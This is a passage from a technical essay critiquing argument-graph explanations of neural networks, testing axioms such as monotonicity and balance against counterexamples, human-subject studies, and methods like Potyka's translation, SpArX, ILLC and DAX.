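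Partial copying gives values in between. If the second witness is equally likely to have copied or to have looked for herself, the probability that she agrees with the first is 0.9 if Tom was there and 0.6 if he was not. Her report therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5, which brings them to 6 to 1. The correct odds can be 16, 6 or 4 to 1 for the same two strengths, so no function of the strengths alone can compute them.

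### Two treatments

Copied evidence only makes a supporter useless. Interactions can turn it into an attacker. Suppose half of all patients with some illness recover without treatment, and 70 per cent recover with either drug A or drug B. The drugs react badly with each other, and only 30 per cent of patients who take both recover. The claim is "this patient will recover", with a base score of 0.5, and "takes A" and "takes B" are its supporters. We can set both rules to match the first three rows exactly and see what they predict for the fourth:

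| Patient takes | Actual recovery | Logistic rule | DF-QuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A only | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| B only | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| both | 30% | 84% | 82% |

The choice of semantics hardly matters, because any semantics that is even weakly monotonic must predict at least 70 per cent for a patient on both drugs. Balance also fails, because the claim has two supporters and no attackers but ends below its base score.

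Relabelling the edges doesn't help. If B is an attacker, giving B to an untreated patient should not raise the recovery rate, but it does, from 50 to 70 per cent. The same goes for A. Every choice of signs fails somewhere in the table, much as it does for the toy network that outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1.

The numbers are invented, but they are coherent probabilities. A doctor who reasoned from them would be right to treat the second drug as bad news for a patient already on the first.

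### What redrawing the graph costs

A defender of the axioms can say that these graphs are badly drawn. The first leaves out the copying and the second leaves out the reaction between the drugs, and both relevant facts should have their own nodes. Prakken makes the related point that a conclusion often rests on a *set* of premises taken together, but a standard bipolar graph has no edges that run from a set.

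In the witness example, we can add the argument "the second witness copied the first" as an attack on the second report. A strong enough attack reduces the report's strength to nearly 0, and the claim returns to 0.80. This doesn't violate monotonicity, because one of the claim's supporters is now weaker. If the copying is only partial, the attack has to reduce the report's strength to 0.29 to give odds of 6 to 1. But we have to calculate 0.29 outside the graph, by working out how the two reports depend on each other from the probabilities in the previous example.

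In the drug example, we can add the argument "takes both", which attacks "this patient will recover". Under the logistic rule, each drug contributes 0.85 to the log-odds, and the new attacker must contribute −2.54 to bring the total to the right value. Giving B to a patient on A now strengthens both a supporter and an attacker, so monotonicity no longer applies to this change.

The new node, "takes both", also has to be strong only when both drugs are present. Weighted edges and a low base score can do this under the logistic rule. DF-QuAD needs two more nodes, "does not take A" and "does not take B", which attack "takes both", because if the two drugs supported it directly, either one at full strength would raise it to 1.

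This repair always works. If every combination of factors has its own node, the logistic rule can reproduce any table of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Ten drugs would need up to 1,013 extra nodes. With these nodes allowed, monotonicity rules out no pattern of evidence, so we learn nothing about the drugs from a graph satisfying it.

In practice most of those combinations may not matter, and a graph with three or four interaction nodes could still be short and accurate. The useful information is then that only three or four were needed, which comes from data about the combinations and not from the axioms. The redrawn graph also loses the simple message that made the axioms attractive. Although it still has an edge for "B supports recovery", whether B will help this particular patient now depends on adding up two paths.

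### Do people weigh arguments this way?

Another defence is that the axioms describe how people reason, so explanations that obey them will seem natural. Researchers have tested some related principles, with mixed results.

Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, showed online participants two dialogues about flu vaccines, each in five steps. They collected 40 usable responses per dialogue from 69 people. At each step the participants used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with every statement. They also judged whether each later statement was a reason for an earlier one, a reason against it, related in some unclear way, or unrelated.

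The participants often disagreed about the graph itself. The first dialogue opens with the claim that hospital staff do not need flu shots, and the reply is that staff are exposed to the virus a lot and would benefit from the shots. Of the 40 participants, 18 marked the reply as a reason against the claim and another 18 marked it as a reason *for* the claim. Polberg and Hunter attribute this split to initial confusion, and most participants later called the reply an attack. At each step of this dialogue, at most half of the participants identified all the attacks that the researchers had intended, and only 7 did so at every step.

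Participants' beliefs barely changed. In the first dialogue, 75 per cent disagreed with the opening claim at all five steps, and 90 per cent agreed with the reply at all five. The average change was smaller than one point on the scale. When a new attacker appeared, belief in its target sometimes fell and sometimes rose. A rise breaches monotonicity only if the participant saw the new statement as an attacker and believed it, and the small changes may have been noise.

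Polberg and Hunter also describe an earlier experiment by Rahwan and colleagues that comes closer to monotonicity's condition on attacks. It used ten short dialogues, such as one in which Louis brakes and the car slows down. Participants became less confident in the first conclusion when an attacker appeared (the brake fluid was empty). They became more confident again when another argument attacked the attacker (the car had just been serviced), but not as confident as they had been at first.

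Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, tested particular principles. They recruited 98 master's students in Belgrade, gave them a short tutorial, and asked them to rate the strength of arguments on a four-point scale in 16 tasks. All the students read the arguments as text, and 57 of them also saw the attack graph. The average compliance rates, in per cent, were:

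| Principle | Condition | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Adding unconnected arguments doesn't change a ranking | 73.1 | 88.8 |
| Anonymity within a task | Arguments in matching positions in one graph get equal ratings | 71.5 | 91.4 |
| Anonymity between tasks | Two graphs of the same shape get the same ranking | 24.9 | 63.5 |
| Void precedence | An argument without attackers beats any argument with attackers | 47.3 | 73.0 |
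| Maximality | An argument without attackers gets the top rating | 38.8 | 57.2 |

The graph helped on all five measures. But the graphs had no base scores, which makes some of the failures hard to interpret. In one task, Ichiro says that the tennis association should give more money to young players. No other argument attacks this, so maximality requires the rating "very strong". Only 12 per cent of the text-only group and 21 per cent of the graph group gave the top rating to both of the unattacked arguments in that task. The rest may have found one of them unconvincing. In a QBAF, that argument would have a base score below 1, and the lower rating would not violate any axiom. Anonymity between tasks has the same weakness, since it requires people to treat a murder case and a painter's marriages alike if the attacks have the same structure.

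*Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation* (Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger study, with 1,048 participants from the UK and the US. Each person rated one set of three arguments, in which C attacks B and B attacks A. In the neutral version, A is "it's not going to rain today", B is that there are clouds, and C is that they are cumulus clouds, which do not produce rain. The other version was about whether natural water is healthier than water from a laboratory. Some participants in each version saw a graph. A technical error made the group sizes very unequal, from 116 to 400.

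Simple reinstatement requires A to be stronger than B, because C counters B, and C to be at least as strong as A. Between 10.3 and 16.5 per cent of participants complied with it, depending on the group, compared with 44.4 to 69.8 per cent for void precedence. Showing the graph did not significantly change compliance with either axiom. The topic did affect compliance with void precedence, as the version about natural water reduced the odds by 71 per cent.

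In the neutral version without a graph, the average ratings out of 5 were 2.30 for A, 3.16 for B and 4.14 for C. Petrović and colleagues suggest that A was rated low because it is a claim with no reason attached. If so, most participants may have broken reinstatement without breaking monotonicity. The logistic rule, which satisfies strict monotonicity, can produce the same order as the participants' ratings. If A, B and C have base scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, the rule with weights of −1 gives them final scores of 0.13, 0.49 and 0.90.

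Petrović and colleagues suspect that the graph helped in Belgrade because the students had first completed a tutorial. The results in *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026) are consistent with this. Its second experiment partly replicated the Belgrade findings, but seeing a graph did not help with newly added principles such as simple reinstatement. A brief tutorial significantly improved performance on several principles, and drawing a graph helped people who had not been shown one. To some extent, then, people learn from the researchers to comply with the principles.

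The experiments by Vesic and colleagues and by Petrović and colleagues used only attacks. Participants never had to weigh supporters against attackers, so the experiments are not evidence about balance or about the half of monotonicity that concerns support.

### Comprehensible is not the same as faithful

Even if a better experiment found that nearly everyone complies with balance and monotonicity, the axioms could still be wrong as norms, because people can share a mistake. For example, someone who counts copied testimony twice complies with strict monotonicity. Prakken gives such experiments the more modest role of checking whether a theory uses concepts that people can apply, since a theory of good reasoning is of little use to people who can't follow it.

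In this role, the axioms are meant to make explanations of networks comprehensible. If people expect extra support to strengthen a claim, and the surrogate's arithmetic behaves that way, they should be able to predict how the surrogate will respond when an argument changes. Researchers could measure this directly by showing people a graph, changing one argument and asking them to predict the new result.

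No survey can show whether the *network* gives that result. Suppose a network has learned the recovery rates in the table above, and its surrogate has one support edge from each drug. For a patient on both drugs, the surrogate outputs 84 per cent, but the network outputs 30 per cent. A doctor who sees two supporters will not be surprised by the 84 per cent, so she has no reason to check the network.

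## Does an ordinary neural network already satisfy the axioms?

If a network were itself an argument graph that obeyed the axioms, we would not need to check whether a surrogate's arithmetic matches the network's. Potyka's translation comes close to this for networks of logistic neurons. Each neuron meets nearly all the axioms, once we reword some of them to allow for learned weights. But this guarantee covers only a neuron and its direct inputs. We can infer little from it about how the network's inputs affect its output, which is what the loan applicant and the doctor want to know.

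### From network to graph

In Potyka's translation, each neuron is an argument, and each connection is a support if its weight is positive and an attack if its weight is negative. A neuron with bias b has base score β = φ(b), where φ is the logistic function. Input neurons have no bias, so their base scores are the input values.

To compute a final strength, the logistic rule has to get the bias back from the base score. The term ln(β / (1 − β)) does this, because it is the inverse of φ. The rule then adds the weighted strengths of the parents and applies φ again, exactly as the neuron does. Written out in full:

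σ(a) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − β) / β) × e^(−Σ weight × parent's strength))

Officially, the final strengths are the limit of a repeated update. Every argument starts at its base score, and each round recomputes all the strengths from those of the round before. Take an input x with value 0.9, a hidden neuron h with bias −1 and a weight of 2 on x, and an output neuron o with bias 0.5 and a weight of −3 on h:

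| Round | x | h | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

In round 1, o still uses the old value of h, so its own value is wrong. By round 2, h has settled and o is right. In a graph without loops, each round settles at least one more layer until all the values are final. Forward propagation gets the same values with less work by computing the layers in order, so that each neuron uses only settled values.

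In a network with loops, the argument strengths may never settle. Potyka proves that they do settle if the largest number of parents times the largest weight is below 4, because the logistic curve's slope is never more than 1/4. In an example with six parents per argument and weights of 0.7 and −0.7, the product is 4.2 and the strengths end up cycling between two states. Feed-forward networks have no loops, so they avoid this problem.

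### A theorem about weights of 1 and −1

Potyka's theorem covers the fourteen axioms listed earlier, with exceptions only at base scores of exactly 0 and 1. As Potyka notes in a later summary, a trained neuron can't have these base scores because its bias would have to be infinite. An input can have a base score of exactly 0 or 1, but the exceptions don't affect it because it has no parents.

Most of the proofs take a line or two. Adding an attacker increases the exponential in the formula and so lowers the argument's strength, which proves the half of monotony that concerns attacks. Directionality holds because the formula uses only an argument's parents, so a new edge can only change arguments downstream of it.

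The theorem assumes, however, that every support has weight 1 and every attack has weight −1. Potyka assumes this because the axioms come from papers about graphs without edge weights. Trained networks have many different weights, which make some of the axioms fail as worded. Suppose a neuron has bias 0, a supporter at 0.5 with weight 4, and an attacker at 0.5 with weight −1. The two strengths are equal, so balance requires the neuron to stay at 0.5. But the weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the neuron outputs 0.82.

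The natural repair is to compare weighted strengths, meaning each parent's strength times the size of its edge's weight. The supporter then counts as 2 and the attacker as 0.5, and the rise to 0.82 is what balance requires. Going through the whole list for the logistic rule gives the following:

| Axiom | With real weights |
|---|---|
| Independence, directionality, stability, neutrality, resilience | hold as worded |
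| Anonymity | holds if renaming keeps the weight of each edge |
| Equivalence, monotony, reinforcement, Franklin, weakening, strengthening, duality | hold for weighted strengths |
| Open-mindedness | holds if the weights of the added edges do not shrink towards 0 |

*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) uses weighted strengths in this way and adds axioms about the weights. An edge of weight 0 has no effect, and an argument whose incoming edges all have weight 0 keeps its base score. Adding an edge of any weight can change the strength of only its target and the arguments reachable from it. In graphs without loops, increasing the weight of a support never weakens its target, and increasing the weight of an attack never strengthens its target. All four semantics compared earlier satisfy these axioms.

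Their weights lie between 0 and 1, with the attack or support label kept separate. The logistic rule doesn't need this limit, because a sum works with weights of any size, but DF-QuAD does. Without it, a supporter at 0.8 with weight 3 would contribute a factor of 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, and the factors of two such supporters would multiply to 1.96, which would push the target down. *Deep Arguing* (2026) applies the logistic rule with arbitrary real weights to graphs that are not MLPs, so it too relies on the reworded axioms.

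The rewording makes the axioms less appealing. "The stronger side wins" sounds like a principle of good reasoning. For a logistic neuron, the reworded version is that the output is above φ(b) when the positive terms outweigh the negative ones, which just describes adding up terms and applying an increasing function.

### Balance depends on what counts as the starting point

In this translation, the base score is what a neuron outputs when all its inputs are 0. Whether 0 is a sensible starting point depends on the choice of input encoding.

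Suppose a neuron in the loan network has bias −1 and a weight of 2 on an input that is 1 for employed applicants and 0 for everyone else. Its base score is 0.27, and a supporter raises this to 0.73 for an employed applicant. Recoding the input so that 1 means *unemployed*, and changing the bias to 1 and the weight to −2, leaves every applicant's output unchanged. But the base score is now 0.73, and the employed applicant's only attacker has strength 0, so it has no effect. Both graphs satisfy balance, yet they give different explanations for the employed applicant's score of 0.73.

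The axiom can fail under a different translation. *From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to a Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Giordano, 2021) also treats neurons as arguments, negative weights as attacks and positive weights as supports, but only arguments without incoming edges use their base score. Every other argument has strength φ(Σ weight × parent's strength), although a bias could still enter as an edge from an argument whose strength is always 1.

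Directionality still holds after this change, but Giordano notes that neutrality and weakening cannot be expected to hold. With the logistic function, an argument with base score 0.9 drops to 0.5 when it gains an edge of weight 0, and one with base score 0.2 rises to 0.38 when it gains a single attacker that contributes −0.5. Both translations can describe the same network, so whether that network satisfies weakening depends partly on which translation is chosen.

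### Other activation functions

Few modern networks use logistic neurons throughout. Ayoobi and colleagues extend the translation in the *SpArX* paper to any activation function φ that is strictly increasing, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1. The base score is again φ(b), and the final strength is:

σ(a) = φ(φ⁻¹(β) + Σ weight × parent's strength)

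Because φ is strictly increasing, it has an inverse φ⁻¹, and φ⁻¹(φ(b)) equals the bias b. Every argument's final strength then equals its neuron's output, according to the paper's first proposition.

The proposition also includes ReLU, a popular function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. This means ReLU has no inverse, so the paper defines a substitute inverse that returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The substitute works only for neurons with a positive or zero bias.

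The proposition is false for a ReLU neuron with bias −1 whose weighted inputs add up to 2. The network computes max(0, −1 + 2) = 1. In the argument graph, the base score is max(0, −1) = 0, the substitute inverse maps this to 0, and the final strength is max(0, 0 + 2) = 2.

The proof in the supplementary material fails at one step, where it replaces φ⁻¹(φ(b)) with b. This replacement is correct if φ is invertible, but for ReLU with a negative bias b, φ⁻¹(φ(b)) is 0. The proof makes the same replacement for the input layer, where a negative input value would also become 0.

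Replacing the inverse with another function wouldn't help, because neurons with different biases can have the same base score. Neurons with biases of −1 and −3 both have base score 0, but when their weighted inputs add up to 2, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. No function of the base score and the sum can give both outputs.

This is easy to fix by giving every ReLU neuron a base score of 0 and adding one argument with a fixed strength of 1, whose edge to each neuron has that neuron's bias as its weight. The neuron with bias −1 then has a permanent attacker, and its final strength is max(0, 0 − 1 + 2) = 1, the correct value.

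Ayoobi and colleagues use ReLU for the hidden neurons in all their experiments, so this is not a rare case. It doesn't affect their faithfulness scores, which they compute by running the smaller network directly, but it does affect anyone who recomputes the strengths from the published graph definition.

Even with the arithmetic corrected, ReLU neurons satisfy fewer axioms than logistic ones. If the base score is φ(b), a neuron with bias −1 and one supporter contributing 0.4 stays at 0, although strengthening requires it to rise. A neuron with bias 1 and an attacker contributing −2 falls from 1 to 0, which resilience forbids. Treating the bias as an edge removes these two violations, but strict monotonicity still fails, because raising the supporter's contribution from 0.4 to 0.8 in the first example leaves the output at 0. The remark in the *SpArX* paper that the semantics meets "almost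 all desiderata" applies to the logistic rule, not to the networks in the experiments.

The output neurons in those experiments use softmax, which the proposition doesn't cover either. Softmax violates directionality because it divides by a total over all the output neurons, which makes each output depend on neurons that have no path to it.

### An untrained network passes too

Potyka's proof doesn't depend on training, so every neuron in a logistic network with random weights meets the same reworded axioms. Shuffling the weights of a trained loan network would make its decisions worthless, but its neurons would still meet the axioms.

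Some interpretability metrics have a similar problem. Sparse autoencoders break a network's internal values into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers often score these features by how well an automatically written description fits them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) finds that features from transformers with random weights can get scores "surprisingly similar" to those from fully trained models. It recommends checking any such method against a randomised network.

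We know in advance that a random logistic network will satisfy the axioms, so satisfying them can't be evidence that a graph shows what the network has learned.

Every network of this type satisfies the axioms, so they can't help us choose between two explanations of the same network. A defender could reply that the axioms were only meant as a minimum, and that a random network does compute something, which a faithful graph should describe correctly. The paper on random transformers makes a similar concession, that even a random network may preserve or amplify structure in its inputs. The reply seems right about the minimum, since the translation does label each edge correctly, in that a supporter always raises a logistic neuron's activation.

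### Monotonic edges, non-monotonic network

The toy network described earlier computes a function called XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Ayoobi and colleagues trained a version with four hidden ReLU neurons, and the *SpArX* paper gives the neurons' outputs for all four cases:

| x₀ | x₁ | Hidden neurons 1 to 4 | Target output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.7, 0, 1.8, 0 | 1 |
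| 1 | 0 | 0, 2.3, 0, 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

We can work out the signs of the edges from these values. Neuron 1 outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, so its bias is at most 0. It outputs 1.7 when only x₁ is on, so its weight on x₁ is at least 1.7. It outputs 0 again when both inputs are on, so its weight on x₀ is at most −1.7. So x₁ supports neuron 1 and x₀ attacks it. The same reasoning applies to neuron 3, and the roles of the inputs are reversed for neurons 2 and 4. The paper merges neurons 1 and 3 into one argument and neurons 2 and 4 into another, and both support the output.

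The effect of switching x₀ from 0 to 1 depends on x₁, even though every neuron obeys monotonicity. If x₁ is 0, neurons 2 and 4 turn on and the output should rise from 0 to 1. If x₁ is 1, neurons 1 and 3 turn off, neurons 2 and 4 stay off, and the output should fall from 1 to 0.

This happens because x₀ has two kinds of path to the output. It supports a supporter through neurons 2 and 4, which raises the output, and attacks a supporter through neurons 1 and 3, which lowers it. Which effect is larger depends on x₁. This doesn't violate the axiom, because several parents change at once, as with the public holiday in Ana's graph.

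Yin and colleagues' own theory has this limit. They guarantee the direction of an edge's effect on the final claim only when there is a single path from the edge's target to that claim. With several paths, they say, the effect can be non-monotonic even though the semantics satisfies their monotonicity conditions. They defend the narrower result by arguing that many applications use tree-like graphs, where there is only one path.

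An MLP's graph has no loops, but it is far from a tree. With one hidden layer, changing a single *weight* still moves the output in a predictable direction, because each hidden neuron has only one edge to the output. This is no longer guaranteed with two fully connected hidden layers. Changing an input *value* has no such guarantee in either case, because each input reaches the output by several paths.

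Monotonicity carries over from an input to the output if all the paths between them have the same sign, where a path is negative if it contains an odd number of attacks. One of the *SpArX* paper's graphs, for a network that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, has two such inputs: having ten or more prior offences, and a recidivism flag. Each attacks an attacker of the prediction and supports one of its supporters. Both paths are positive, so each feature raises the predicted risk in the graph as drawn. However, the drawing leaves out edges with low weights, and one of those could belong to a path with the opposite sign.

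In a full network, such agreement is unlikely to arise by chance. If each weight's sign were random, the probability that all 50 paths from an input through a single hidden layer of 50 neurons agree would be about 1 in 560 trillion. Trained weights don't have random signs, and paths with mixed signs don't always cause a reversal, because one sign may dominate for every realistic input. But someone has to check the network for reversals, since the theorem about single neurons doesn't rule them out.

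### Negative strengths and dips

Even for a single neuron, the result relies on the logistic function's output never being negative and always rising with its input.

Tanh lacks the first feature. A tanh neuron with bias 0.5 has a base score of 0.46. If it gains a supporter with weight 1 and strength −0.5, and no attackers, its total input and its output both fall to 0. The added supporter has weakened the neuron, which violates both balance and monotony. Reinforcement still holds. For example, if the supporter's strength rises from −0.5 to −0.2, the neuron's output rises from 0 to 0.29.

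Mossakowski and Neuhaus anticipated this in their work on strengths outside the range from 0 to 1. They restrict several axioms, including neutrality, weakening and strengthening, to parents whose strength is at least 0, but they put no such limit on reinforcement. In their example of arguments on a social media site, 1 means that all voters accept an argument and −1 means that all reject it. They leave open whether a rejected argument's support for another claim should count for nothing or count against that claim. Their optional symmetry axiom treats support from an argument at −0.5 as equal to an attack from one at 0.5.

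A tanh neuron always follows the symmetry rule because its output depends only on the product of weight and strength. We could therefore restore balance and monotony by labeling edges by the sign of that product, as Albini and colleagues do in their introductory example. However, the graph would then no longer give one fixed description of the network.

GELU, which many transformers use in their MLP layers, also lacks the second feature. It multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The output is almost z for large positive inputs and almost 0 for large negative ones, but it dips below 0 in between. As the input rises from −2 to −0.75, the output falls from about −0.05 to about −0.17.

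Suppose a GELU neuron has bias −2 and a single supporter whose contribution grows from 0 to 1.25. The neuron weakens throughout, even though the supporter's strength and weight are both positive. This time reinforcement fails too. Relabelling the edge as an attack doesn't help, because the same supporter strengthens the neuron once the pre-activation rises above −0.75.

The dip also breaks the translation. Biases of −2 and −0.1 both give a base score of about −0.046, but if the weighted inputs add up to 1, the neuron with bias −2 outputs −0.16 and the one with bias −0.1 outputs 0.73. As with ReLU, the base score doesn't determine how the neuron behaves. An edge from a constant argument can again carry the bias, which corrects the outputs but doesn't remove the dip.

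Raising a GELU neuron's input can lower its output, but by no more than about 0.17. Whether a drop of that size matters depends on the neuron's weights into the next layer.

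## How faithful are argument graphs built from small networks?

Potyka's translation turns a network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 50 neurons and three outputs into a graph with 2,850 edges. Compressing the network to a readable size changes what it computes, and Ayoobi and colleagues measured how much SpArX graphs differ from the original network. Other methods keep the network unchanged and build the graph from scores for how much each part mattered to one prediction.

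### Merging neurons that behave alike

SpArX starts by running a dataset through the network and recording what every hidden neuron outputs on every input. The distance between two neurons i and j in the same layer is:

δ(i, j) = √( Σ over inputs of (output of i − output of j)² )

K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then sorts the neurons in each layer into as many groups as the user wants. In the trained XOR network, for instance, the two neurons that respond only to x₁ are 0.1 apart, and each is more than 2 away from the neurons that respond only to x₀.

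In a global explanation, which should hold for all inputs, the neuron that replaces each group has these parameters:

- bias = the average bias in the group
- weight from group C₁ to group C₂ = Σ over i in C₁ of the average weight from i to the neurons in C₂

Merging neurons averages their incoming weights and sums their outgoing weights. Suppose two neurons output 1.7 and 1.8 and feed the next neuron with weights 0.6 and 0.5. Together they contribute 1.92. The merged neuron outputs about 1.75 and has an outgoing weight of 1.1, so it contributes about 1.93. Deleting one of the two neurons instead would lose about half the contribution.

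A local explanation covers one input and its surroundings. SpArX generates random neighbours of the input and gives each a weight π = exp(−distance²/σ²), where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Biases are averages as before, but each neuron's outgoing weight now gets multiplied by that neuron's output divided by the merged neuron's output:

weight from C₁ to C₂ = Σ over neighbours of π × Σ over i in C₁ of (output of i / output of C₁) × (average weight from i to C₂)

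This gives weights of the right size only if the values of π add up to 1, which the printed definition doesn't require. It also divides by 0 whenever a merged ReLU neuron is off.

The two rules can differ on whether an edge is an attack. Suppose two merged neurons output 1 and 3 on an input, and their outgoing weights are 2 and −1. In the original network they contribute a total of 2 − 3 = −1. The merged neuron outputs 2. Under the global rule its outgoing weight is 2 − 1 = 1, so it is a supporter that contributes 2. Under the local rule, applied to this input alone, the weight is 2 × 1/2 − 1 × 3/2 = −0.5, so it is an attacker that contributes −1. The local graph matches the original network's contribution on this input, but both graphs satisfy the same axioms.

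### Two measures of unfaithfulness

Write M for the original network and μ for the compressed one. Ayoobi and colleagues measure prediction fidelity and structural faithfulness by their opposites, so lower scores are better:

- input-output unfaithfulness = Σ over inputs of π × Σ over output neurons v of (value of v in M − value of v in μ)²
- structural unfaithfulness = Σ over inputs of π × Σ over hidden and output neurons v of (value of v in M − value in μ of the neuron that replaces v)²

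The global versions leave out π. Both measures are plain sums, so they grow with the number of inputs, and the structural one also grows with the number of neurons. A score of 0.03 therefore means little by itself, and we can only use the scores to compare methods that explain the same network on the same data.

Neither formula has a term for edges. Peacock, Mansi and colleagues found in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks* that this kind of compression generally preserves scores for each argument's contribution but does not preserve scores for single edges.

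A third measure, cognitive complexity, is the product of the numbers of merged neurons in each hidden layer, which equals the number of paths from one input to one output. A network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons has 2,500 such paths. Compressing it by 60 per cent leaves 20 neurons per layer and 400 paths.

### Against pruning and LIME

Ayoobi and colleagues compare SpArX with two other methods in their main experiments, which use networks of this size. They report that SpArX can give more faithful explanations than existing approaches.

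The first is Hessian-aware pruning (HAP), which shrinks a network by removing the parts that matter least to its training error, as estimated from second derivatives. Engineers usually retrain a pruned network so that the remaining neurons can compensate for the deleted ones. The networks here were not retrained, which handicaps HAP as a compression method but is right for an explanation, because a retrained network could reach the same answers in a different way from the original.

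The second is LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a linear model to the network's behaviour on nearby inputs. On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species with four measurements each, SpArX at 60 per cent compression has a local input-output unfaithfulness of 0.0257, compared with 0.3212 for LIME.

That is a twelvefold difference, but the two surrogates are very different in size. The compressed Iris network still has 540 edges, whereas a linear model needs about four weights per species. We would expect a surrogate that takes most of its arithmetic from the network to match it more closely than a linear model does. The comparison shows that SpArX's extra size makes it more accurate. It doesn't show whether people can use a graph with 540 edges, and Ayoobi and colleagues leave studies with human users for later. Their drawings hide the low-weight edges, so a reader sees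 a smaller graph than the one that scored 0.0257.

In *ProtoArgNet*, Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2025) build the same idea into an image classifier. The classifier compares patches of an image with learned examples, such as a bird's beak or tail, and combines the matches in a module that works like an MLP, which SpArX can then compress. Accuracy on birds is 85.4 per cent and doesn't change when merging removes 80 per cent of the module's 400 hidden units. At 94 per cent compression it drops to 85.1 per cent. These figures measure accuracy, not how faithful the compressed module is to the full one. This paper has no user study either.

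### Compressing one layer at a time

SpArX groups the neurons of every layer by how they behave in the original network. But compressing the first layer slightly changes the inputs to the second, and the errors can build up with depth. *ILLC* compresses the first layer, runs the data through the result, groups the second layer by its new outputs, and continues to the last hidden layer. It takes earlier errors into account when grouping neurons, but it merges them by the same rule as SpArX, so it doesn't undo those errors.

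The experiments use one dataset, with 30 measurements of cell nuclei from each of 569 breast tumours. The nine networks have 5, 10 or 20 hidden layers of 100, 200 or 500 neurons, and all are compressed by 80 per cent. Global structural unfaithfulness falls in all nine, by between 0.2 and 9.3 per cent. Global input-output unfaithfulness falls in six and doesn't change in three. The best result is a fall from 0.0337 to 0.0137, in the network with 10 layers of 100 neurons. In the local tests, structural unfaithfulness is slightly worse in two of the nine networks (0.5517 against 0.5459 in one, 0.1351 against 0.1350 in the other).

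The paper overstates two improvements by dividing by the new score instead of the old one. The fall from 0.0131 to 0.0104 is 21 per cent, not 26, and the fall from 0.0079 to 0.0044 is 44 per cent, not 79. The tables also don't show how much the scores vary between runs. This matters for differences this small, because K-means can return different groups from different starting points.

According to the abstract, ILLC keeps the attacks and supports more consistent, but the paper includes no measurement of this. It also leaves out the argument graphs, on the grounds that the method for drawing them hasn't changed. The graphs would be hard to draw anyway, because a network with 20 layers of 100 neurons, compressed by 80 per cent, still has 20²⁰ (about 10²⁶) paths from each input to each output.

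### Graphs built from relevance scores

Deep Argumentative Explanations (DAX) keep the argument graph small. Albini and colleagues build it from a few layers of a network, for one prediction at a time, and show the user only the strongest attackers and supporters.

In this method the axioms come first, because they guide the choice of strengths. One candidate is dialectical monotonicity, a strict version of monotonicity adapted from Baroni and colleagues. Another is additive monotonicity, which requires an argument's strength to equal the total strength of its supporters minus that of its attackers. Albini and colleagues build three versions:

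| Task | Network | Strengths come from | Properties adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify news articles or film reviews | small convolutional network | relevance propagation | dialectical and additive monotonicity |
| Name the object in a photo | VGG16, a large convolutional network | Grad-CAM, which uses gradients | the same two, with supports only |
| Predict reoffending | one hidden layer of 8 neurons | activations and weights | counterfactuality |

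Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the value of the output neuron and passes it backwards through the network. If neuron j has relevance R and parent i contributes z(i, j) to its input, then i receives this share:

share of i = R × z(i, j) / (sum of all parents' contributions to j)

For example, if node j has relevance 2 and its parents contribute 3 and −1, the parents receive relevance 3 and −1. DAX draws them as a supporter with strength 3 and an attacker with strength 1. Additive monotonicity holds because 3 − 1 = 2, the relevance of j. If we ignore biases, as the DAX formulas do, it holds for any network, trained or random, because the parents' shares always add up to j's relevance. Dialectical monotonicity follows, since a stronger set of supporters has a larger total.

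Their introductory example uses the absolute value of a neuron's activation as its strength. As they point out, this breaks additive monotonicity because it ignores the weights. It also breaks dialectical monotonicity when the neurons use tanh, although they say it doesn't. A tanh neuron whose inputs add up to −0.5 outputs −0.46, so its strength is 0.46. Adding a supporter that contributes 0.2 raises the output to −0.29 but lowers the strength to 0.29.

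Counterfactuality, which the reoffending version uses, comes closest to a claim about interventions. A supporter is critical if removing it would switch its target off. The formula tests this by subtracting the supporter's contribution from the target's output, but the contribution is part of the target's input, before the activation function is applied. For example, a hidden neuron whose inputs add up to 2 outputs tanh(2) = 0.96. A supporter that contributes 1 counts as critical because 0.96 − 1 is below 0, but if we remove it, the inputs add up to 1 and the neuron still outputs tanh(1) = 0.76.

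Sukpanichnant, Rago and colleagues (2022), in *Neural QBAFs*, also use LRP but set every base score to 0 and let strengths be negative. They prove all twelve properties they list, mostly from the fact that the shares add up. One holds trivially because it concerns arguments with different base scores, and here all base scores are the same. Their "balance" covers only arguments without attackers or supporters, and most papers call this property stability. The full version of balance would also follow from additive monotonicity.

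Directionality isn't on the list, and LRP would violate it. LRP passes relevance backwards from the output, so a new connection from a hidden neuron to the output can give relevance to every input that feeds that neuron, although no path leads from the output to those inputs. This is reasonable for a score that measures contribution to the final answer, but we can't use directionality to decide which arguments to leave out.

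The two methods also label edges differently. Suppose the word "goal" activates a neuron that counts against the topic "business". In DAX, the word supports the neuron and the neuron attacks the topic. In a neural QBAF, the word attacks the neuron because the word's relevance for the topic is negative. An attack in a neural QBAF therefore doesn't always lower the activation of the neuron it targets.

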